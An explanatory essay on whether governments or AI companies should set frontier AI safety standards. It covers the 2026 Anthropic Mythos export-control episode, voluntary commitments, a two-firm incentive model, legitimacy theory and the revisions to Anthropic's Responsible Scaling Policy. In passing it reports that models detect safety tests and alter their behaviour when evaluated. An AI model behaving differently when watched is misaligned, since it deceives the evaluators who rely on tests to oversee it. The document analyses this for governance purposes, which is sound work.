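# Who should set AI safety standards, governments or companies, and when companies should publish their own

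## What safety standards are and what AI companies publish

An AI safety standard is a requirement for how developers must build, test or release an AI system, specific enough that somebody can check whether they met it. Governments write such requirements into law, and AI companies publish their own on their websites. Governments and companies disagree about who has the right to set them. The disagreement is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because the maker of such a model is often the first to learn that it can do something dangerous. If a company finds that its new model could help an attacker break into computer networks, somebody has to decide whether the company may release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. The company also has to decide whether to make its own answers to those questions public.

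In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said that it could not share its new model, Claude Mythos, with the public because hackers might use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Anthropic gave access to a chosen group instead. *Project Glasswing*, the company's page describing the scheme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about), and Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start on fixing them.

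In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with guardrails meant to block answers in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and that the company responded by switching off both models for everyone. The Associated Press (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. Anthropic objected, in a statement carried by LBC, that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*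 that by 30 June the department had reviewed its national security concerns and lifted the restrictions.

So a company and a government each decided, within three months, who could use the same family of models. Anthropic publicly explained its decision and described the tests behind it. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the legal basis. Anthropic's complaint suggests that the two sides disagreed about how much risk is tolerable. But the company also spoke of a "misunderstanding", and outsiders could not tell whether it was that or a real disagreement without the text of the order.

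### The four tasks in setting a standard

Setting a standard involves four tasks: choosing how much risk is acceptable, turning that choice into tests and thresholds, checking whether developers comply, and punishing those who do not. One body can do all four, or several can divide them.

Older industries often express acceptable risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure every twenty years. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate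 how often a part will fail, but no experiment can determine how much danger the public should accept. Someone has to make that judgement on other people's behalf, so setting the acceptable level of risk raises the problem of legitimacy more than the other tasks do. Legitimacy is the right to make rules that others have reason to accept, as distinct from the power to impose them.

Frontier AI mostly lacks such numbers. Developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's rules require extra safeguards or a halt. They run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has reached one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes the main methods. Some are fixed sets of questions or tasks that test, for instance,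 whether the model has the skills to aid a cyberattack. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and adapt their attempts to the particular model. A threshold works as an if-then rule. For example, if the model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. The risk left after the safeguards is called residual risk, and the developer still has to decide whether it is low enough.

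The tests are weaker evidence than they look. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and a red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they added safeguards as a precaution. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a model's abilities alone don't determine its risk, because harm also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to attack and by what route. For example, the skill that made Mythos dangerous in a hacker's hands was the reason to give it to people who maintain software.

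Many developers also assess marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to some baseline. Some use their own previous model as the baseline, while others use a competitor's model or human performance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a steady rise in total risk, because each release, whichever company makes it, may add only a little to the one before.

Governments have so far left much of this to the companies. Under the commitments that developers signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, each company was to say for itself at what point a severe risk would become intolerable without further safeguards. That hands companies the choice of acceptable risk as well as the design of the tests. The results are patchy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) 

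study of company frameworks, found that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published a single authoritative set, although the Seoul summit made that a goal.

Lawmakers also use "threshold" to mean the line between developers a rule covers and those it doesn't. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, set this threshold at $100 million in training costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls such lines imperfect because most risks vary continuously. A model that cost $101 million to train is not suddenly more dangerous than one that cost $99 million, but officials can measure cost.

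Checking is the least developed of the tasks. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own rules. The Commerce Department's order does not fill that gap, because it came after Fable 5 was in public use. Punishment usually depends on the state. A company that breaks its promise may lose customers or good staff, but it pays no fine unless a law or contract makes the promise enforceable.

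Companies can write safety standards while the state enforces them, as under California's SB 53. The law requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The company decides what to test for and which precautions to take, but it breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework.

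This is a form of co-regulation, in which the state sets duties or supervises and companies write the detailed rules. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and police the rules themselves. Arrangements with the same label can differ considerably. SB 53 lets the company choose how much risk to accept, whereas American aviation has a public number for acceptable risk. Anyone who argues that government should be responsible for safety standards, whether because it has democratic authority or because companies have conflicts of interest, therefore needs to say which tasks the argument covers.

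### Four things a company can publish

A safety position is anything a company publishes about what safety requires. Some positions only describe what the company does, while others propose changes to the law for everyone, so it helps to sort them by whom they would bind.

A description of practice does not bind anyone. It usually takes the form of a system card, in which a developer records how it trained and tested a model and what limits it found. Anthropic published one for Mythos, with a separate account of how the model finds and fixes vulnerabilities. A description should be judged mainly on whether it is accurate and complete. Regulators have an interest in seeing more of them because developers know things that outsiders do not, such as what went wrong during development and how a model scored on internal tests. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) urges laboratories to also publish a map of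 their governance and a register of their decisions, and argues that this would help competitors little because it reveals how a company is run rather than what its models can do. Other laboratories could also be compared with the first one to publish this information.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about a company's own conduct that no law obliges it to make or keep. The most detailed kind is the frontier safety framework, in which a company states which dangerous abilities it tests its most advanced models for and what it will do if it finds them. Other commitments concern a single decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to improve security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest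 frontier model to address security* (2026). A promise this specific is a safety standard for one company, since anyone can compare it with what the company does, but the company can withdraw it. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, recalls that Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed that commitment in 2025.

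Conditions on customers bind people outside the company. Developers set them out in acceptable use policies, which list what users may and may not do with a model, and enforce them by vetting customers and closing accounts. A customer who dislikes the conditions can go to another supplier, if a comparable one exists. A company can overreach most easily here, by using its own rules to decide matters it has no right to decide for others. For example, a hospital or an army that depends on a model may find that the supplier has used its contract to settle questions that the hospital or army considers its own.

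Conditions also depend on the company keeping control of the model. With open weights, anyone can download a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, and run a copy on their own machines. The maker can still forbid certain uses in a licence, but it cannot see most of what users do, withdraw the copies, or make users apply the filters it runs on its own servers. For such a model, nearly everything depends on the decision to release it, because the company can correct little afterwards.

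A company's proposal for rules that bind everyone has the widest reach, because the rules would cover competitors and people who have never dealt with the company, but it has no force until a legislature or an agency adopts it. In its 30 November announcement, Anthropic made such a proposal alongside its own delay, urging federal action on pauses in AI training. The delay needed nobody's consent, and Anthropic bore the direct cost. A federal pause would impose costs on its rivals, so the proposal calls for a different kind of scrutiny, including of what Anthropic stands to gain.

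A practice can move from one of these categories to another over time. Wildeford points out that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. Once enough developers have adopted a safety practice, a court may treat it as reasonable care and apply that standard even to a company that never promised anything. Companies can therefore help create a binding standard without proposing a law, by adopting the same practice and disclosing that they follow it.

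### From voluntary commitments to law, 2023–2026

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading American developers, and in August China's interim measures on generative AI took effect. Governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act entered into force the same year, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December. Companies published new and updated frameworks around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December. In June 2026 the US government imposed and then lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's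 models. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. On 3 December DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, published a risk management policy (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026).

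## The argument for leaving safety standards to government

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, has argued since at least 2024 that AI companies should not police themselves. His September 2026 article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is about the need to make AI laboratories decide in the public interest. He and other critics rely on four premises: the public should decide how much risk it bears, companies profit from lax rules, one company's rule does not bind its rivals, and only the state can force companies to comply. If all four hold, government should set binding safety standards. Concluding that companies should also stop publishing their own standards requires further premises.

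### Who bears the risk and who profits

If a company releases a model that could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, the patients bear part of the risk, even if they have never used the model. Engineers cannot decide for them whether the model's benefits justify that risk, and democracies normally leave such judgements to representatives whom voters can remove. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, ask whether the people who wield AI's power will write its rules, or whether "democratic institutions answerable to the public" will. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seems to agree with them. At the G7 summit in June 2026 he warned governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make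 it enforceable* (2026).

The premise is strongest for severe harm to outsiders. A company and its customers can settle many smaller safety questions themselves, such as how readily a chatbot should write violent fiction, and few people would want a legislature to decide those.

Wheeler and Baer also hold the premise about profit. They argue that the internet industry invaded privacy and spread misinformation because companies chose to push costs onto society and keep the savings, and that many of the same firms are now well placed to dominate AI. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, similarly called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure" in October 2026, after AI leaders had signed a "constitution" for policing themselves, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*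 (2026). In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler objects that President Trump's AI accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

This history is evidence about Google and Meta, and weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not build the businesses that Wheeler and Baer describe. The premise is also too simple, because a company can profit from strict rules if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot, and an unreliable product loses customers. But the company still has a financial stake in how strict the standards are, whether it gains from tighter or looser ones, and that is reason enough not to let it set them alone.

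### A market with two firms

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) blames competition more than greed for companies' failure to regulate themselves. He argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model. He quotes Anthropic, which said it abandoned a safety guarantee because it did not feel it made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

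An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure works. Two firms split a market worth 10, so each earns 5. Precautions cost a firm 2. If only one firm takes them, its product comes out later or does less, so it loses 3 in sales to its rival. The table gives each firm's profit, with firm A's first.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 8 |
| **A is careless** | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

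Whatever B does, A earns 5 more by being careless: 8 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 5 instead of 0 if B is careless. B faces the same choice, so both end up careless. Of the 5 a firm gains, 2 comes from saving the cost of precautions and 3 from sales. A firm with no rivals would therefore take precautions if the penalty for carelessness were just over 2, but a firm in this market would do so only if it were above 5. With a penalty of 6, for example, care is the better choice in both cases, because a careful firm earns 3 instead of 2 against a careful rival, and breaks even instead of losing 1 against a careless one. The penalty has to exceed 5 on average, so if inspectors catch only one careless firm in four, the fine must be more than 20.

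Publishing a promise to be careful changes these numbers only if the firm loses something by breaking it. If the firm would lose goodwill worth 1, the promise is easy to make, but carelessness is still more profitable. If it would lose more than 5, the firm will keep its word. But a firm that cares only about profit would not make such a promise alone, because it would earn 0 while its careless rival earned 8.

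The two firms would not solve the problem by agreement either. They earn 5 each when both are careless and only 3 each when both are careful, so they have no commercial reason to agree to be careful, however often they deal with each other. The public bears the harm from carelessness, which the table does not include. Sales lost by one firm go to the other, so society gains whenever precautions prevent more than 2 in harm per firm.

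Now suppose that one firm's managers care about safety for its own sake and would give up to 3 in profit for their firm to take precautions. Acting alone would cost 5, so they don't. A rule that bound both firms would cost them only 2, so they support it. The same managers can therefore drop a safety promise and ask for regulation, and be sincere both times. This may partly explain why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, though they may also have commercial reasons.

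The example assumes that customers do not reward care. If a lone careful firm gained more than 2 in sales instead of losing 3, it would take precautions without any rule. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Blair Levin propose a system in which the market would reward firms that exceed a minimum standard. Banks and hospitals may well pay more for a model they can trust. But customers pay for their own safety, and most of the people a cyberattack or a biological weapon would hurt are not the customers.

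### What it takes to compel

Wheeler and Levin warn of a "race to the bottom" and argue that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest link and has nobody to enforce it. Two years later, the Brookings article on the G7 made the same point about standards that companies had offered to develop with governments, saying that if compliance is voluntary, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly says that the new AI accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

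Private experts can write much of a rule, and a regulator or court can make it hard to ignore. "Only the state can compel" is therefore still too strong if it means that only officials can write binding rules. Wheeler and Levin give several counterexamples. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) applies an industry-developed code to parts of American finance, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An industry-led group writes the policies that prevent blackouts on the North American grid, and a federal energy regulator oversees the group. The American Medical Association sets standards for doctors, and courts consider whether a doctor followed them when deciding liability.

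International standards can work this way too. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them face blacklisting in the financial markets. After the 2008 financial crisis, an international committee drew up capital requirements for banks, and national regulators enforce them.

Companies could try to bind each other to safety standards by contract, but Wheeler and Levin note that a joint safety effort among competitors might hide an anticompetitive alliance. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department jointly told companies that sharing information about cyberthreats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Wheeler and Levin suggest similar guidance for AI. Companies may therefore need assurance from the government before they are willing to sign even a safety agreement.

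The premises therefore support public authority more strongly for some standard-setting tasks than for others. Government should decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears that risk. It also has to back the penalties, because a company will not fine itself more than it stands to gain from breaking a standard. Someone other than the company should check compliance, because the company has a financial interest in the result. Government can write the tests itself, as China's often does, but it can also let specialists write them and reserve the right to reject the result.

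### Objections and replies

**Companies know more than officials.** Wheeler and Levin accept this, writing that only the most technically sophisticated people can tell where AI's risks lie. They think policymakers should encourage "those who know the most" to set standards for what counts as harmful AI and how to detect it, with government acting "less as a dictator of practices" and more as an overseer. This gives companies a large part in writing tests, but it doesn't let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because knowing how likely a harm is does not entitle anyone to accept it on behalf of others. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued more generally in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that democratic processes carry an authority that superior knowledge alone does not.

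Governments can also hire experts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. FDA reviewers can still assess how most of them perform, but frontier models are harder to assess. Rost cites evidence that these models detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour, so even an evaluator with full access may not learn what a model will do once it is in use. A company's own testers have the same problem, and if nobody can test a model reliably, the company's superior knowledge is a weaker reason to trust its judgement.

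**Governments are slow.** Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023) welcomed the voluntary commitments by AI companies that the White House announced in July 2023, because companies and officials can create and refine such promises "much faster than hard law proposals". Wheeler concedes part of this in *Governing the AI Transition* (February 2026), which counted more than 300 AI bills in the US Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and warned that lawmakers tend to "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". The European Union has faced delays even after passing its AI Act. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities the Act requires.

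Governments can move fast when they are frightened. Axios reported that fears about cyberattacks drove the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Anthropic episode took 18 days from order to repeal, which was fast but hardly amounted to a standard. A better reply to the objection that government is too slow is that a law need not contain the details that go out of date. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device specify in advance which changes it may make, and a new review begins only if a change falls outside those limits. A legislature could likewise set the acceptable risk and the duty to test for it, and let an agency revise the tests.

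**Governments may fail to act.** Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* gives three reasons why meaningful regulation has not arrived: power over AI has shifted from public to private hands, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and the global processes for handling shared problems work badly. The United States set up its first federal review framework for frontier models only in June 2026, by executive order, and the framework is voluntary (Liu 2026, Federation of American Scientists). A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model before a law exists still has to respond. It therefore has good reason to write and follow its own rules until there is a law, but this does not entitle it to keep setting them afterwards.

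Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that no single jurisdiction can constrain what AI capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. He writes that rules for how people use AI look feasible, but rules for how anyone develops it face much tighter limits. Countries thus face the same two-firm problem as companies, which seriously limits the argument for state authority. A government can control what companies sell in its own market, but it cannot stop training in another country without that country's help. Companies can do even less about their foreign rivals, so the objection supports international agreement rather than company rule.

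**Industry may capture the state.** Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, and critics on both the right and the left have raised this objection to several 2026 proposals. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an attack on self-regulatory organisations, the private bodies that set and enforce rules for an industry, usually under a government regulator. It described them as opaque and unaccountable, with powers that belong in government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026) recalls that attack but defends such a body for frontier AI. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …* (2026) allows these organisations a narrow role but denies that they can replace public oversight. The Cato Institute (2026) sees the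 appeal of letting technical experts run the evaluations while a federal agency keeps the final word, but doubts, given the history of securities regulation, that the division would stay so clear.

The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep regulators independent of the companies, for example through public funding and limits on staff moving between the two, but not a good reason to let companies regulate themselves. Rost points out that companies that write and apply their own rules already have the powers they would gain by capturing a regulator.

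**A government can use safety powers to punish a company or favour its rivals.** It may also be a customer that resents a supplier's limits, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Outsiders could not judge the reasons for the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was unpublished. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, complain that political leaders have swung between promoting AI, leaving it to industry and demanding strict approval before release, and they want Congress to legislate. A statute reduces the danger of misuse because it fixes the rules in advance and a company can go to court when an official departs from them. The objection is therefore stronger against executive discretion than against standards that a legislature has passed and published. The danger of misuse also gives companies a reason to state their safety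 positions openly, since outsiders need both accounts when officials and a company disagree about a model.

Some writers reject the conclusion altogether. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes Adam Thierer's libertarian view, which favours "permissionless innovation" and holds that government should enforce existing laws and use non-binding tools to help industry regulate itself. This view is attractive where mistakes are small and a court can compensate the victims afterwards. It fits the most severe risks, such as a pandemic, badly because a company may be unable to pay for the harm and payment would not undo it.

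### From binding standards to company silence

Even if government should set binding standards, it does not follow that companies should keep their own positions to themselves. Anyone may publish a proposal for a tax law, though only a legislature can pass one. Wheeler and Levin want enough transparency to make auditing and enforcement possible, and they do not ask companies to stay silent. Anyone who does want silence must also argue that publishing rules pre-empts law, misleads the public, or amounts to the company claiming an authority it lacks.

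A detailed company framework may pre-empt government standards if lawmakers conclude from it that the problem is under control, or copy the company's way of defining the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by recommending rules, Google also helps define what counts as an AI problem. This concern has some merit, because California's law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which gives legal force to their choices about which risks to measure and how.

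The evidence that company rules delay law is weaker. The White House commitments of 2023 were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, so they were written to be replaced by law. Federal review was still voluntary three years later. This is consistent with the theory that the promises reduced pressure on Congress, but also with the simpler explanation that American politicians feared losing the AI race. Even if company rules do delay law, not publishing them would be a poor remedy, because companies would still talk to lawmakers in private and critics would have no text to respond to.

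Published rules can mislead. Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* calls corporate ethics guidelines "techwashing" if no outsider enforces them. Tech Policy Press found that the 2023 commitments were vague or incomplete about accountability, enforcement and timelines. A reader may take comfort from a promise so loose that the company could hardly break it. In terms of the two-firm example, breaking such a promise carries no penalty, so the promise changes no one's conduct. But the fault is in the vagueness. If a company says which tests it will run, by what date, and what result would stop a release, its critics can catch it breaking its word.

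The premise about authority rests on a confusion between publishing a rule and imposing one. A company that delays its own model, or proposes a law, imposes no rule on anyone else. It does exercise power over others when it decides whom to serve, on what terms, and what risks its releases create for strangers, but it exercises that power whether or not it publishes its reasons. Anthropic would have had to choose who could use Mythos even if it had said nothing, and its power would then have been harder to see.

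If companies made no public commitments, regulators would also lose evidence. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, but it is hard to accuse a company of breaking its word if it has promised nothing in public. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argues that the testing and reporting seven companies promised in 2023 would produce extensive documentation for the agency to use. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, went further and described the FTC as charged with enforcing the commitments. So a company can be penalized for breaking a published promise even without an AI law. It is uncertain whether the penalty would exceed what the company gains by breaking its word. A company can also avoid the risk by promising less, which is a good reason for the law to require every company to publish.

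A company should not publish the details of an attack that its model has learned to carry out, but it can give them to a government evaluator in confidence. This justifies withholding particular facts, but not the company's thresholds or its reasons for releasing the model.

### Tests of legitimacy

A company can thus be free to publish its views without having the right to impose them on others. Political theory offers four tests for whether a company is only publishing its views or is ruling others.

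*Authorisation* concerns where the right to decide comes from. That right usually comes from elections and statutes, but a person can also consent to a rule by signing a contract. Following John Rawls, Rost asks whether those in charge justify their decisions with reasons that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. A company's contract with its customers authorises some rules for them, but none for people who never signed it.

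Rost adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part account of *accountability*. Others must be able to see what the decision-maker did, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A published framework contributes mainly to the first part. It gives an agency or a court something to ask about, but it doesn't create a body with the power to demand answers or impose consequences.

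Affected people also need *the power to contest* a decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another when it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's life. A kindly master still dominates, because having the capacity is enough. Elizabeth Anderson applied a related idea to employers in *Private Government* (2017). She calls government private when it treats its orders and its reasons for them as none of its subjects' business. A laboratory with excellent intentions can still dominate the people its decisions endanger if they have no way to challenge those decisions.

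Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. The same body can therefore have authority over one subject and lack it over another, so a rule's legitimacy depends partly on its *scope*, the range of people and subjects it covers. A developer may well know better than a hospital how often its model gets a drug dose wrong, which gives the hospital good reason to defer to it on that subject, but the developer has no comparable claim to decide which patients the hospital should treat first.

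The more people a company's rule affects, the harder these tests are to pass. A company needs nobody's authorisation to describe its own testing. If it imposes a condition on customers, it needs their consent and must give them some way to object. It needs public authorisation for a rule that exposes the whole public to a severe risk or protects it from one.

### Whether voluntary commitments fail the tests

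In April 2026, Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, published the most systematic attempt to apply such tests to AI. He rated six arrangements on six dimensions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Four of the six appear below. Corrigibility means that somebody can correct or halt the AI systems, subsidiarity means that decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them, and resilience means that the arrangement survives the failure of one of its parts.

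| | FDA device rules | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | adequate | strained | strained | failing |
| Accountability | strong | strained | adequate | failing |
| Corrigibility | strong | adequate | failing | strained |
| Non-domination | adequate | strained | strained | failing |
| Subsidiarity | adequate | adequate | adequate | strained |
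| Resilience | strained | adequate | strained | failing |

The last column covers the White House commitments, those made at the Seoul summit, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rost judges that they fail on legitimacy because the laboratories define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results without democratic authorisation. On accountability, he cites Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its framework, which outside observers described as a weakening. Nobody could require the company to justify the change or penalise it for making it. He also judges that they fail on non-domination, because people affected by a release have no say in it and companies can rewrite their commitments whenever they like.

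Rost acknowledges two weaknesses in his method. He did all the rating himself, with a scheme he devised, and he says that another analyst could reach different results in borderline cases. He also says that his sample cannot show whether the commitments do badly because the models are so capable or because voluntary arrangements are weak by design. This second weakness matters less than it may seem, because the commitments could fail for either reason.

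Rost's individual ratings are more open to dispute. An arrangement fails his standard for legitimacy if it exercises "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorisation. A laboratory exercises that kind of authority when it decides to release a model that could endanger the public. It needs no democratic authorisation to describe its own precautions in a document, yet Rost rates the two together. He is also a little harsh about authorisation, since an elected administration negotiated the White House commitments, even if Congress and the public took no part.

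The ratings for corrigibility look inconsistent. The UK AI Security Institute is rated as failing because it cannot compel a company to do anything. No outsider could compel the companies under the voluntary commitments either, yet those are rated only as strained because the companies can correct themselves. They could do that just as well while the Institute was testing their models. Rost says that a reviewer might reasonably give the commitments a failing rating on corrigibility.

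Some of Rost's other claims are now out of date. He wrote that no institution could compel a frontier laboratory to withdraw a model, but two months later the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two. He treats California's law mainly as a duty to report incidents, but it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Those developers can now face legal consequences for breaking their promises, which would probably raise the rating for accountability from "failing" to "strained". These changes still support his larger point, because each improvement came from government.

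Whether Rost's overall verdict is fair depends on what the commitments are compared with. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), argued that an institution's legitimacy depends partly on whether it does better than the feasible alternatives. They were writing about international bodies, but the test applies here too. The commitments do reasonably well compared with no rules at all, and Rost credits the laboratories with building evaluations and thresholds that no law required. But they do badly on nearly every dimension he measures when compared with a law that a legislature could pass and enforce. His verdict is fair when the commitments are judged as the public's main protection against frontier AI, which is how governments were using them for the most capable models.

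Rost's criticism would be unfair as a judgement of publishing itself. He could criticise the 2025 revision of Anthropic's framework because the company had published both versions. He also relies on a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the laboratories' policies vary substantially and share no threshold for a dangerous capability. METR could not have made that comparison if the companies had kept their policies private. Rost warns that disclosure does not restore oversight when the same company writes the rules, runs the tests and explains the results. The remedy is an outside body with the power to check the company's work, and that body would need the documents too.

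## Safety frameworks written by companies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It credited the idea to ARC Evals, an evaluation group that also helped it design tests of how well a model can act on its own. The group, now called METR, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so it is partly checking a system it helped invent. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and keeps earlier versions online with a list of changes, so outsiders can see how its commitments changed as models improved and competition grew.

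### From a threshold to a safeguard

The first policy defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place before a model needed them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

The threshold for biological and chemical weapons best illustrates how the policy works. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the tests that its staff could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company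 also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies end.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block dangerous content. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply with its policy. It has an interest in saying so, but a company that cared only about sales might not build filters that turn away paying customers.

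Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, staff experts draft a report on the risks and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

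The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches, though staff can report to another executive instead. So in most cases, two people inside the company decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the evidence meets that standard.

### How one threshold changed

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI can do AI research. Such AI could improve its successors faster than anyone can test them or prepare safeguards. The table gives the main wordings, from the policy's list of changes and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

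| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No separate threshold for AI research |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: it can dramatically speed up the rate of scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
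| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further |

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Because the gains multiply, doubling that rate would require a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) in one year, not 18.

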